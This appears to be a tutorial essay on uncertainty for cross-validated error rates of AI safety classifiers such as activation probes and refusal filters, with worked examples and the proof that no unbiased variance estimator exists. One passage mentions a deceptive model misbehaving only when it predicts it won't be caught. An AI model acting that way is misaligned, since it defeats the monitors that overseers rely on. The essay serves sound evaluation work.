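# Reporting uncertainty for cross-validated error rates of AI safety classifiers

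## What a cross-validated error rate measures

Cross-validation estimates how often a trained model will be wrong on new cases when one small set of labelled examples must be used for both training and testing. The developer divides the examples into equal parts, trains a model on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, repeats this for every part, and averages the error rates. *Practical Considerations and Applied Examples of Cross-Validation for Model Development and Evaluation* (Wilimitis and Walsh, 2023) dates the idea to the 1930s and its most common form to the 1960s. The paper recommends cross-validation for health care, where data sets are often small, costly and private.

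Developers use cross-validation to evaluate AI safety classifiers, which here means any trained models that label a prompt, an output or an action of an AI system as harmful or harmless. Some are monitors, which raise an alarm, and some are refusal filters, which stop the system from answering. Cross-validation gives a single number, such as an error rate of 3.5%. It is hard to say how far off that number might be, partly because people use "the error rate" to mean different things.

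### Two kinds of error

One such system is Google DeepMind's monitor for cyberattack requests to its Gemini models, described in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The monitor is a probe, a small model that takes Gemini's activations as input and returns a score. Activations are the internal numbers that Gemini computes anyway while it processes a prompt. If the score is above a fixed operating threshold, the system can intervene instead of continuing with the answer. Running a second large language model over every prompt could double the cost, whereas a probe adds almost nothing, so a developer can use it to screen all traffic. Anthropic has built a similar system for Claude, in which a probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier.

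A safety classifier's miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful cases it lets through. Its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless cases it flags. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. This trade-off is difficult in cybersecurity because attackers' and defenders' requests often look similar. Kramár and colleagues choose their threshold by minimising a weighted combination of the two rates, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over benign traffic, which users experience as refusals of harmless questions.

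An overall error rate doesn't show this split, and it depends on the mix of test cases. Anthropic tested a classifier for nuclear weapons queries on hundreds of synthetic prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful. If only a quarter had been harmful, the same detection and false alarm rates would have given an accuracy of 98.7%.

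### Why harmful examples are scarce

Ordinary traffic supplies as many benign examples as needed, but harmful ones are harder to get, for reasons that vary by case. Anthropic built the nuclear classifier with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which had to keep some of its information classified, while Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Neither side could share real conversations, so the test prompts were synthetic.

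Some monitors look for misbehaviour by the AI system itself, which may be very rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, prepare for a future in which developers have thousands of examples of good behaviour and only a few of bad, either because training has mostly worked or because a deceptive model misbehaves only when it predicts that it won't be caught. They train probes on as few as one to ten positive examples. In their main experiments they set no positive examples aside for tuning, reasoning that a team with so few could not spare any.

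Labels also go out of date. Wu and Wei (*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, 2026) note that each new model or area of harm needs a newly trained probe and new labels. They found many public safety data sets too easy or too small, so they built six of their own, each with up to a million labelled examples and a separate test set of 36,000. A team with that much data doesn't need cross-validation. But this approach requires producing realistic examples in bulk, which seems unlikely to work for every kind of harm. When Tyagi and Heimersheim used a language model to turn a few real spam messages into ten or twenty times as many, their probes got worse, apparently because the probes had begun to fit the style of the generated text.

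### Hold-out, K-fold and leave-one-out

Suppose a team has 400 labelled prompts, 100 harmful and 300 benign, and wants to train a refusal filter on them. These numbers are invented, but the scale is realistic. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) scores its jailbreak detectors by 5-fold cross-validation on 240 prompts for one language model and 400 for another. The samples were this small because of limited computing power, not a lack of labels.

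Training on all 400 prompts and counting errors on the same 400 would understate the classifier's error rate on new prompts, because the classifier will have fitted quirks of those 400. Arlot and Celisse (2009) explain in *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* that the remedy is to split the data so that the test examples are independent of the training examples.

The simplest split is the single hold-out. The team shuffles the prompts, sets 80 aside, trains on the other 320 and tests once on the 80. The classifier hasn't seen the test prompts in training, but the test set is small. If it contains 20 harmful prompts, each miss changes the miss rate by five percentage points. The team also loses 80 labels it could have used for training.

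K-fold cross-validation uses every prompt for both purposes, at different times. With K = 5 it goes like this:

1. Divide the 400 prompts at random into five folds of 80. Stratify the folds, meaning that each gets the same mix: 20 harmful and 60 benign.
2. Put the first fold aside and train a classifier from scratch on the other 320 prompts.
3. Run that classifier on the 80 prompts in the first fold. For each prompt, record a held-out error: 1 if the label is wrong, 0 if it is right.
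4. Do the same for the other four folds, with a new classifier each time.
5. Average the 400 held-out errors.

Wilimitis and Walsh warn that when one class is rare, purely random folds can contain very different shares of it, or none at all. They consider stratified folds necessary when the classes are highly unbalanced.

Every step that learns from the data must be repeated in each round of cross-validation. *Genomic approaches in the management and treatment of breast cancer* calls this absolutely critical, and lists normalisation and gene selection among the steps to repeat. For a probe, the equivalent steps would be choosing the layer and threshold. A related mistake is to try many configurations and report the cross-validated score of the best one. *Just Add Data*, which describes the automated modelling tool JADBio, explains that this score is too good because the best configuration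 was probably luckier than average on those particular folds.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets K to the number of examples. The team trains 400 classifiers, each on 399 prompts, and tests each on the one prompt left over. This takes little time for a logistic regression on stored activations but may be infeasible for a large fine-tuned model.

After any of these procedures, the team usually trains once more on all 400 prompts and deploys the result. Schulz-Kümpel, Fischer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for "the" Generalization Error* that practitioners rarely want to leave valuable data out of the final model. In the 5-fold case, the team has then trained six classifiers. It tested and discarded the first five, and deployed the sixth without testing it on any prompt outside its training data.

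### Three targets

The average of the 400 held-out errors could estimate any of three error rates. Each is a target, a quantity that an interval around the estimate might be meant to contain.

The error of the deployed classifier is the probability that this classifier, trained on these 400 prompts, mislabels a new prompt from the same source. If the team had drawn a different 400 prompts, it would have got a somewhat better or worse classifier. Averaging the error over all the sets of 400 it might have drawn gives the average error of the training procedure. The average error of the K fold classifiers is the mean of the error rates that the team's five discarded classifiers would have on an endless supply of new prompts. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* (Bayle, Janson and colleagues, 2020) builds its intervals for this last quantity.

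Suppose the deployed classifier would be wrong on 4.2% of new prompts. The training procedure averages 3.9% across training sets of 400 prompts, so the team drew a slightly unlucky set. The five fold classifiers, each trained on only 320 prompts, average 4.4%. A cross-validated estimate of 3.5% is then too low by 0.7 percentage points for the deployed classifier, 0.4 for the training procedure and 0.9 for the fold classifiers.

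The literature uses several names for these quantities, including two symbols from Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*:

| Target | What stays fixed | Other names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error of the deployed classifier | The 400 prompts and the classifier trained on them | "Risk" (Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues); Err_XY (Bates and colleagues) |
| Average error of the training procedure | The training recipe and the number of prompts | "Expected risk" (Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues); Err (Bates and colleagues) |
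| Average error of the K fold classifiers | The 400 prompts and their division into folds | "k-fold test error" (Bayle and colleagues) |

An operator about to deploy a filter wants to know the error of that particular classifier. A researcher comparing two ways of training filters wants the training procedure's average error across data sets, because the results on any one data set depend partly on luck. Bates and colleagues make the same distinction, though their analysis suggests that cross-validation estimates the procedure's average error better than the deployed classifier's error. The average may also be useful to operators who retrain a probe with the same procedure for every new model, at least to the extent that the new model's activations resemble the old one's. Nobody deploys the fold classifiers, so their average error is of interest mainly because statisticians can prove more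 about it.

*Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) points out that cross-validation evaluates the procedure at the size of the training sets it used. In the example, each of those sets has 320 prompts, while the deployed classifier was trained on 400. More data usually helps, so the estimated error rate tends to be slightly too high.

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues think that the gap between the deployed classifier's error and the procedure's average is often negligible for constructing intervals, provided the learner's error converges faster than one over the square root of the sample size. For flexible learners with many input features, such as random forests, they say the gap can be substantial. Safety probes trained on a few hundred prompts can also have many input features. On a language model with seven billion parameters, the simpler of the two probes that Wu and Wei train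 has 3,584 weights, about eleven times the number of prompts in a training set of 320. Regularisation (a penalty on large weights) constrains such a probe, but it would be unwise to assume that the gap is negligible.

### Standard errors, intervals and coverage

If the team repeated the whole exercise many times, each time with 400 new prompts from the same source, new folds and new classifiers, the cross-validated error rate might be 3.5% the first time, then 4.25%, then 2.75%. The variance of the estimate is the average squared distance of these results from their own mean. Its square root is the standard error, which is easier to interpret because it is in the same units as the error rate. The results vary mainly because each repetition uses different prompts to train and test the classifiers.

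In reality the team has one set of 400 prompts and one result, so it has to estimate the standard error from the same data it used to compute the error rate. An estimator is a rule for computing such an estimate. It is unbiased if the average of its estimates over all the imagined repetitions equals the true value, though any single estimate can still be far from that value.

A confidence interval is a range computed from the data and meant to contain the target. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it. Its coverage is the share of repetitions in which it contains the target, which should be 95%. If the team's standard error is half the true one, and the estimates are normally distributed around the target, coverage drops to about 67%.

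Coverage always refers to a particular target, so an interval can have good coverage for one target and poor coverage for another. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar point about benchmark scores for language models. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The average score can estimate both. The simple standard error (the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of their number) gives valid intervals for the wider population but needlessly wide ones for the fixed benchmark.

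### The running example

Back to the 400 prompts. Over the five folds, the classifiers miss 8 of the 100 harmful prompts and flag 6 of the 300 benign ones. The miss rate is 8% and the false-alarm rate 2%. The overall error rate is 14 out of 400, or 3.5%. (With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the same two rates would give 5%.)

Most people would estimate the uncertainty with the formula that NIST describes, which divides the standard deviation of all the held-out errors by the square root of their number. Bates and colleagues call the resulting intervals "naïve", and naive standard error is a fair name for the figure the formula gives. When every held-out error is 0 or 1 and 3.5% of them are 1, the standard deviation is √(0.035 × 0.965), or about 0.184. Dividing by √400 = 20 gives 0.0092. The team can report an overall error rate of 3.5% with a standard error of 0.92 percentage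 points and a 95% interval from 1.7% to 5.3%.

That calculation assumes that the 400 held-out errors are independent, which would be reasonable if the team had run 400 new prompts through one finished classifier. Here they are not independent, because the 80 errors in a fold all come from the same fitted classifier, and each prompt that tests one of the five classifiers has helped to train the other four. There is no general formula to replace the calculation, since *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proves that no estimator of the cross-validated error rate's variance is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

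## Why the variance has no unbiased estimator

The proof uses only means, variances and covariances, plus a symmetry assumption. Bengio and Grandvalet assume that the examples are drawn independently from one source and that their order does not affect training. This makes the prompts statistically interchangeable before the data are seen, and likewise the folds. The 400 held-out errors therefore have a simple pattern of dependence.

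### Three numbers for all the dependence

The number of held-out errors is n and the size of a fold is m, so n = 400 and m = 80 in the running example. Every error has the same variance σ² and the same mean μ, which is the average error of the training procedure on 320 prompts. Two different errors have covariance ω if they come from the same fold and γ if they come from different folds.

The variance of an average equals the average of all the entries in the covariance matrix, the table that pairs every error with every error, itself included. With 400 errors the matrix has 160,000 entries, but only three different values:

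| Pair | Number of entries | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An error with itself | 400 | σ² |
| Two errors in the same fold | 400 × 79 = 31,600 | ω |
| Two errors in different folds | 400 × 320 = 128,000 | γ |

Averaging them gives the variance of the cross-validated error rate:

variance = σ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

For the 400 prompts, the variance is 0.0025σ² + 0.1975ω + 0.8γ. The weight on γ is 320 times the weight on σ², so even a covariance γ much smaller than σ² can make up much of the total.

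The within-fold covariance ω is the variance, across training sets, of the classifier's true error rate, so it can't be negative. Once a fold's classifier is trained, its errors on fresh prompts are independent of each other. They covary only because a different training set would have produced a better or worse classifier, which would have shifted all 80 errors in the same direction.

The between-fold covariance γ has two causes. Any two of the five training sets share 240 of their 320 prompts, and the prompts that test either classifier also help train the other. The second cause remains even in 2-fold cross-validation, where the training sets don't overlap, because each half of the data trains the classifier that the other half tests. Yousef (2019), in *Estimating the Standard Error of Cross-Validation-Based Estimators of Classification Rules Performance*, expects γ to be positive, since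 similar training sets should produce classifiers that behave similarly. That seems likely in most cases, but Bengio and Grandvalet's bounds allow γ to lie anywhere from −σ²/4 to σ² in the 5-fold case.

With stratified folds, the symmetry holds only within each class, because harmful and benign prompts have different error rates. The argument therefore applies separately to the miss rate (n = 100, m = 20) and the false-alarm rate (n = 300, m = 60). For the overall error rate, it is simpler to ignore the stratification from here on.

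### The proof

Suppose a formula estimates the variance from the 400 held-out errors. Bengio and Grandvalet assume that the formula is smooth enough to expand as a sum of a constant, multiples of single errors, multiples of products of two errors, multiples of products of three, and so on. They then take the expectation of the sum. A product of three errors contributes a third moment, which the true variance does not contain, so all such contributions must cancel if the formula is to be unbiased for every distribution. The same is true of every other kind of term except products of two errors (which include squares).

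That leaves the quadratic estimators, which multiply each product of two errors by some chosen weight and add up the results. The expectation of a squared error is σ² + μ². For two errors in the same fold the expected product is ω + μ², and for two errors in different folds it is γ + μ². Let a be the sum of the weights on the squares, b the sum of the weights on same-fold products and c the sum of the weights on different-fold products. Whatever the individual weights are, the expectation of the estimator is

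a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

An unbiased estimator needs this to equal the true variance for all possible values of μ, σ², ω and γ. Matching the two expressions term by term gives four conditions:

- a = 1/n, from the σ² terms
- b = (m − 1)/n, from the ω terms
- c = (n − m)/n, from the γ terms
- a + b + c = 0, because the true variance has no μ² term

The first three values add up to n/n, which is 1, but the last condition requires them to add up to 0. No choice of weights can satisfy both requirements, so no unbiased estimator exists. The same is true for leave-one-out cross-validation. With one example per fold, there are no same-fold pairs and b drops out, but a and c still add up to 1 rather than 0.

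The estimator that meets the first three conditions is the square of the cross-validated error rate, here 0.035² or 0.001225. Its expectation is the variance we want plus μ², so the team could estimate the variance without bias by subtracting an unbiased estimate of μ², but it has none. It can't use the squared error rate again, because the difference would always be zero. The product of two independent held-out errors would work, since its expectation is exactly μ², but the team doesn't know that any two errors from one run of cross-validation are independent.

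*The out-of-source error in multi-source cross validation-type procedures* (Afendras and Markatou, 2016) gives a general version of this result for any variables that share an unknown mean, variance and pairwise covariance. The variance of their average has no unbiased estimator, and neither does the squared mean, the variance or the covariance. If one of the last three is known, the other two can be estimated without bias.

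Bengio and Grandvalet give an example of such an exception. If a team had several separate training sets, each with its own separate test set, γ would be zero by construction. The third condition would then disappear, c could equal −m/n, and the remaining conditions would hold. But a team with that much data would have little reason to use cross-validation.

### One draw of the average

The same paper explains the result a second way, through the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. One can rearrange the 400 errors into 400 uncorrelated combinations, and the eigenvalues are the variances of those combinations. There are only three distinct eigenvalues:

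| Part of the errors | Number of combinations | Variance of each |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences within folds | n − K = 395 | σ² − ω |
| Differences between fold averages | K − 1 = 4 | σ² + (m − 1)ω − mγ |
| Overall average | 1 | σ² + (m − 1)ω + (n − m)γ |

The variance of the cross-validated error rate is the value in the bottom row divided by n. The data contain 395 draws for estimating the value in the top row and four for the middle row, but only one for the bottom row, and a single draw can't show how much such draws vary. Similarly, daily rainfall readings from across a city during one July show how the days and districts differ, but not how much July rainfall varies from year to year.

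Assuming a particular distribution for the errors doesn't solve this problem. Bengio and Grandvalet note that even if the errors were normally distributed, the maximum likelihood estimate of the variance would be undefined.

Shuffling the same 400 prompts into new folds and repeating the procedure, say a hundred times, reduces split noise, the part of the variance that comes from randomly assigning prompts to folds. But the runs are not independent draws, because they all use the same prompts. If those prompts happen to be unusually easy, every run will give a low error rate, and the runs will agree closely.

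Nadeau and Bengio (2003), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, had already proved a parallel result for random splits. In that design, the team draws a random test set, trains on the rest, and repeats this J times with a new draw each time, so some prompts may serve as test cases more often than others. As Afendras and Markatou restate the result, no linear or quadratic combination of the errors gives a generally unbiased estimator of the variance here either. The proof is shorter because any two of the J test results have the same covariance. An unbiased estimator would need weights on squares that sum to 1/J, weights on products that sum to (J − 1)/J, and a total weight of 0, which is impossible because the first two sums add up to 1.

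Random splits also show how badly the independence formula can go wrong. Suppose the team runs 1,000 random splits and the test error rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 0.06 points, and 100,000 splits would give 0.006 points. The team could shrink its error bar indefinitely without labelling another prompt, but the true variance would level off at the covariance between two splits.

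### How far the usual formulas fall short

The bias of the naive variance estimate, which is the square of the naive standard error, follows from the covariance structure. Let C be the average covariance over all pairs of different held-out errors, whether the two errors come from the same fold or from different folds. In the running example, C = 0.198ω + 0.802γ.

When all the errors move up or down together, the differences between them stay the same. The sample variance measures only differences, so its expectation is σ² − C and not σ². (This is exact if the sample variance has n − 1 in the denominator. Using n changes it by one part in 400.) Dividing by n gives the expectation of the naive estimate:

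σ²/n − C/n

The true variance, in the same notation, is

σ²/n + (n − 1)C/n

Subtracting the second from the first leaves −C. On average, the naive estimate falls short by exactly the average covariance between errors.

Even a small C can make the naive variance estimate much too low. If the average correlation between two held-out errors, C/σ², is 1/399, or about 0.0025, the true variance is twice σ²/n, while the naive estimate hardly changes. The correct standard error is then 1.30 percentage points instead of 0.92, and the 95% interval around 3.5% runs from 1.0% to 6.0% instead of from 1.7% to 5.3%. If the estimates are normally distributed, the naive interval would contain the procedure's average error, at a training size of 320, in about 83% of repetitions.

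A correlation as small as 0.0025 is easy to produce. It arises if chance differences between training sets move the error rates of all five classifiers up and down together with a standard deviation of 0.92 points. That much variation would not be surprising for a classifier with an average error rate of 3.5%, trained on a few hundred prompts. The miss rate averages over only 100 harmful prompts. Its naive standard error is 2.7 points, and a correlation of 1/99 is enough to double the variance.

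The fold-spread standard error is the standard deviation of the five fold averages divided by √5. Each fold average has variance σ²/m + (m − 1)ω/m, and any two of them have covariance γ. The formula accounts for ω because anything the 80 errors in a fold have in common affects that fold's average. It leaves out only what the folds have in common with each other. Yousef shows that its bias as a variance estimate is exactly −γ.

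This follows from the eigenvalues too. The expectation of the squared fold-spread standard error is the middle row of the table divided by n. The true variance is the bottom row divided by n, and the two rows differ by nγ.

If ω is larger than γ and γ is positive, the fold-spread formula has the smaller bias, but its estimate varies a lot because it is computed from only five numbers. If the 14 errors fall into the five folds as 2, 3, 2, 4 and 3, the fold-spread standard error is 0.47 points. If they fall as 1, 4, 2, 5 and 2, it is 0.92 points, even though the error rate is the same. A team that chooses the fold-spread formula for its smaller bias may well get a less accurate standard error from its one data set.

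If γ is negative, the fold-spread formula overstates the variance on average, and the naive formula can too. Neither the size nor the sign of the bias can be determined from the errors alone.

### Right-or-wrong errors

The proof may have a gap for classifiers. It requires the four conditions to hold for all values of μ, σ², ω and γ, and Bengio and Grandvalet remark that "there is no constraint linking µ to σ²". That is true for losses in general, but not for a held-out error that is always 0 or 1. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the expected squared error is μ, and σ² must equal μ − μ². With one fewer unknown, the conditions might conceivably become solvable.

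They don't, as a short extension of the proof shows. Replace σ² + μ² by μ in the expectation of the quadratic estimator:

aμ + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

And replace σ² by μ − μ² in the true variance:

μ/n − μ²/n + (m − 1)ω/n + (n − m)γ/n

The terms in μ, ω and γ give the same values of a, b and c as before, so b + c = (n − 1)/n. The terms in μ² now require b + c = −1/n. The two values still differ by 1, so the contradiction remains. With 400 prompts, for example, they are 399/400 and −1/400.

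Terms with a single error are redundant because they have the same expectation as the squares. The constant term must be zero, or the estimate would be wrong for a classifier that never errs. The expectation of a product of three or more different errors is the probability that all of those examples are misclassified, and the variance doesn't depend on that probability.

(The naive estimator satisfies a = 1/n and b + c = −1/n. It fails only the conditions on ω and γ individually, which is why it is unbiased when both covariances are zero.)

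A thought experiment extends this point to all formulas, not just quadratic ones. In the first case, the 400 errors are independent, and each has a 3.5% chance of being 1. In the second case, chance first picks an error rate for the whole data set, either 2.5% or 4.5% with equal probability, and the 400 errors are then independent at that rate. Once the rate is picked, the errors look exactly like those from the first case with that rate. Any formula that is unbiased for independent errors at every rate will therefore correctly estimate the variance within the data set but omit the variance of the rate itself. The omitted variance is one percentage point squared, which is more than the whole naive variance.

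In cross-validation, the five classifiers' training sets only partly overlap, so their error rates would vary together only partly, unlike in the second world. The same problem arises to the extent that they do vary together.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is narrower than its title may suggest. It rules out only estimators that use nothing but the held-out errors from one run and are unbiased for every distribution of the data. It does not cover estimators that also use the prompts themselves or train additional classifiers on subsets of them, or estimators designed for a particular family of training procedures for which something is known about ω and γ.

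A good error bar does not have to be unbiased. Even with fully independent data, the square root of an unbiased variance estimate is a slightly biased estimate of the standard error, and this is accepted in practice. A small bias would be harmless here too. But Bengio and Grandvalet had no theoretical result showing that the bias is negligible in finite samples, and in some of their simulations, ignoring the covariances produced a bias as large as the variance itself.

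Yousef conjectures that the downward bias of the fold-spread formula vanishes as the data set grows, since γ appears to shrink in proportion to 1/n. But the variance also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bias can stay just as large relative to the variance. If the team collected 4,000 prompts instead of 400 and the covariances fell to a tenth, the naive variance would also fall to a tenth, and the true variance would still be twice the naive variance. The error bar becomes accurate only if the covariances shrink faster than 1/n.

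According to O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, whether they do depends on the training procedure and the measure of error. They derive an exact formula for the variance under a wide range of splitting schemes, which includes the 2004 formula as a special case. Each example affects the estimate through its own held-out error and through the classifiers it helps to train, which affect the errors of other examples. In large samples, the variance has a component for each of these two effects and one for the covariance between them. A formula for a fixed model includes only the component for each example's own held-out error.

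The training components vanish, to a first approximation, when cross-validation reports the same smooth loss that training minimises, as when logistic regression is scored by its log-loss. The loss is flat at its minimum, so a small change in the fitted model barely affects it. This argument does not apply to a safety probe trained by logistic regression but scored by its error rate, because training minimises the log-loss, while the error rate depends on how many examples are misclassified at a threshold. The training components may still be small in that case.

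O'Connell and Speiser also prove that the cross-validated estimate is approximately normal in large samples. Under their conditions, any consistent estimate of its variance gives a valid interval for the average error of the training procedure. A variance estimate is consistent here if its relative error tends to zero as the sample grows. This result is compatible with the 2004 theorem because a consistent estimator can be biased at every sample size. The corrected estimators in use rely on this kind of large-sample argument or on assumptions about the correlation between errors.

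### Training on less than half the data

An unbiased estimator of the variance becomes possible if the team trains on fewer prompts. Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-Statistic Estimator for the Variance of Resampling-Based Error Estimators*, consider the average error over all possible splits with a given training size g, instead of the K splits of a single run. This average is a U-statistic, an estimator that applies one function to every subset of a fixed size and averages the results. It has the smallest variance of any unbiased estimator of the training procedure's error at that training size.

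"A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators" proves that the error estimate averaged over all train-test splits has a variance with an unbiased estimator if the number of prompts, n, is at least 2g + 2. This many prompts are enough to estimate μ², the square of the expected held-out error, without bias. One held-out error uses g prompts for training and one for testing, so two independent held-out errors need two sets of g + 1 prompts that share no prompts. The team can multiply the error from one set by the error from the other, then average the products over all the ways of choosing the sets to get an unbiased estimate of μ².

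K-fold cross-validation never meets this condition, because it always trains on at least half the data. With 5 folds and 400 prompts, g is 320 and the team would need 642 prompts. Even with 2 folds, g is 200 and the team would need 402, two more than it has.

With 400 prompts, the training size can be at most 199. There are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to choose 199 prompts out of 400, so the team would have to approximate the average with a random selection of splits. Fuchs and colleagues give a bound on how many splits it needs for a given precision. Their results also require a deterministic training procedure, and their proof that the resulting intervals are valid in large samples assumes that g stays fixed as n grows. The larger problem is that the team would have an unbiased variance estimate for the error rate of classifiers trained on 199 prompts, but it plans to deploy one trained on 400.

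Even a cleverer method probably could not do without the condition. *A variance decomposition and a Central Limit Theorem for empirical losses* (Fuchs and Krautenbacher, 2014) states that the variance of the all-splits average has no unbiased estimator unless n ≥ 2(g + 1). This result covers any function of the data, including functions that involve training extra classifiers, and in that respect it goes further than the 2004 theorem. It depends on the assumption that no function of fewer than 2g + 2 examples can estimate μ² without bias for every distribution. Fuchs and Krautenbacher consider a closely related assumption, about μ itself, intuitive but very hard to prove.

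The remaining option is to collect more data. *Efficient Computation of Unconditional Error Rate Estimators for Learning Algorithms* (Krautenbacher, 2014) constructs an unbiased variance estimator for K-fold cross-validation itself, which exists once new observations are added to the original sample. By the 2g + 2 count, the team with 400 prompts and 5 folds would need 242 more. But it could instead run the deployed classifier on those 242 new labelled prompts and count the mistakes. The errors would be independent given the classifier, so the ordinary formula would apply, and at an error rate of 3.5% the standard error would be about 1.2 percentage points.

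## Choosing how much data to hold out

Without new prompts, the team has to split the 400 it already has between training and testing. Holding out only a few for testing makes the error estimate noisy, but holding out many leaves fewer for training, so the team measures a worse classifier than the one it will deploy, which biases the error estimate upwards.

To compare the options, we assume a learning curve in which classifiers trained on t prompts have an average error rate of 3% + 2/t. The average is then 3.5% for the full data set of 400 prompts, 3.625% for 320, and 4% for 200. The team wants to estimate the rate for the full data set, 3.5%.

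| Design | Training prompts | Test prompts | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50/50 hold-out | 200 | 200 | +0.50 | 1.39 | 2.17 |
| 80/20 hold-out | 320 | 80 | +0.125 | 2.09 | 4.38 |
| 5-fold | 320 each time | 400 in total | +0.125 | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the squared standard error. All three standard errors treat the test errors as independent.

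Moving from a 50/50 to an 80/20 hold-out removes three quarters of the bias but more than doubles the variance, so the estimate gets worse overall. With this learning curve, the best single hold-out uses about 210 prompts for testing, slightly more than half of the total. With a steeper curve, such as an error of 3% + 20/t, the 80/20 hold-out would be better than the 50/50. The 50/50 hold-out would overestimate the error by 5 points on average, and its root mean squared error would be 5.5 points, compared with 3.5 for the 80/20 hold-out and 1.9 for 5-fold cross-validation.

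5-fold cross-validation does best with either curve because it trains each model on 320 prompts and still tests on all 400. The choice matters most for the miss rate, which depends on only 100 harmful prompts. At a miss rate of 8%, the standard error is 6.1 points for the 80/20 hold-out, 3.8 for the 50/50 hold-out and 2.7 for 5-fold.

The 5-fold standard error is the least trustworthy number in the table, because it treats cross-validated errors as independent when they are not. But with the first curve, the true variance of the 5-fold estimate would have to be about 2.5 times the naive value before the 50/50 hold-out did better. The hold-out also has some extra variance as an estimate of the procedure's average error, because it depends on a single training set.

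A hold-out does give an error bar that is easier to defend, because the ordinary formula works for a single finished classifier. The team could even deploy the classifier it tested, and the estimate would then have no bias. With the first curve and a 50/50 split, however, that classifier would be half a point worse on average than one trained on all the data.

### How fast the bias shrinks

With K folds, each classifier trains on n(K − 1)/K prompts. Substituting this into the first learning curve gives a bias of 2/((K − 1)n). For 400 prompts, that is 0.125 percentage points with five folds, 0.056 with ten and about 0.001 with leave-one-out. Doubling the number of prompts halves the bias but divides the standard error by only about 1.4, so the bias shrinks relative to the standard error as the data set grows.

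That conclusion depends on the shape of the curve. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2024), in *Is Cross-Validation the Gold Standard to Evaluate Model Performance?*, prove that for a fixed number of folds the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n for parametric models such as linear regression. It can shrink more slowly for more flexible methods, such as nearest neighbours and random forests. If it shrinks no faster than 1/√n, it never becomes small relative to the standard error, and K-fold intervals contain the deployed model's error too rarely no matter how much data there is. The bias of leave-one-out shrinks faster than 1/n, and leave-one-out intervals remain valid in large samples. These proofs assume a smooth loss, so they don't directly cover an error rate, which is an average of zeros and ones.

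The same paper also concludes, more surprisingly, that K-fold is no better in large samples than scoring the model on its own training data. Training error underestimates the true error and K-fold overestimates it, but the bias of training error is never of a larger order. I would not apply this result to a safety probe, because a linear probe with thousands of weights can often fit a few hundred labels perfectly, and its training error would then be zero whatever its true error was.

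Aghbalou, Portier and Sabourin (2023), in *On the bias of K-fold cross validation with stable learners*, make a weaker assumption and get a more pessimistic result. They assume only that removing one of t training examples changes the loss on any case by at most C/t, for some constant C. Going from 400 training prompts to 320 removes 80 of them, and the changes can add up to C·log(400/320). For K folds, the total can reach C·log(K/(K − 1)), regardless of n. This is 0.22C for five folds and 0.11C for ten.

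Aghbalou and colleagues also construct a regression example that comes close to this worst case. Its penalty on large weights loosens as the sample grows, so 25% more data always lowers the loss by about the same amount. An error rate can't keep falling like that forever, but it might over the range of sample sizes that a team has. They recommend adding a correction term to the K-fold estimate, an idea that goes back to Burman's 1989 work on linear regression, and they prove that the corrected estimate avoids the problem.

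### The number of folds

More folds mean less bias, but leave-one-out takes more computation and is traditionally thought to have a high variance. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) attributes the well-known recommendation of ten stratified folds to a 1995 paper by Kohavi. The usual argument against using many more than ten is that the training sets become nearly identical. With 400 prompts, any two leave-one-out classifiers share 398 of their 399 training prompts, so they will tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging strongly correlated results doesn't reduce the variance much.

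O'Connell and Speiser showed in November 2026 that this argument is misleading. In their variance formula, a prompt's test effect is how much harder or easier it is than average when the team holds it out. Its training effect is how much it raises or lowers the expected error of the classifiers trained on it. The two effects can reinforce each other, as when a mislabelled prompt tends to count as an error in testing and also raises the error of classifiers trained on it. They can also offset each other, as when an unusual attack is hard to catch but training on it improves the classifier.

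K-fold gives every prompt the same weight in both roles. With five folds, each prompt is one of 400 test cases. It also helps to train four of the five classifiers, each time as one of 320 prompts, so its training weight is 4/5 × 1/320 = 1/400. With leave-one-out, the training weight is 399/400 × 1/399, which is 1/400 again. The leading part of the variance is therefore the same for every K:

(V_test + V_train + 2·Cov)/n

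Here V_test and V_train are the variances of the two effects across prompts, and Cov is the covariance between the effects. In this leading part, the covariances between held-out errors contribute the same total for any number of folds, even though more folds make the training sets overlap more and this overlap makes the errors covary.

Random hold-out sets don't test every prompt equally often. If the team draws five random 80/20 splits instead of using five folds, about a third of the prompts are never tested, while others are tested two or more times. When the training effects are negligible, the error estimate from J random splits has (1 + 4/J) times the variance of the 5-fold estimate. This ratio is 5 for one split, 1.8 for five and 1.2 for twenty.

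Beyond the leading part, leave-one-out usually does better. The total variance is the sampling variance, from the random draw of the 400 prompts, plus the split noise, from assigning them to folds. There is only one way to hold out every prompt on its own, so leave-one-out has no split noise. It therefore has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme, provided that the sampling variance doesn't rise with the size of the training set. In simulations with 250 observations and two smooth losses, O'Connell and Speiser found that the variance fell steadily from two folds to leave-one-out.

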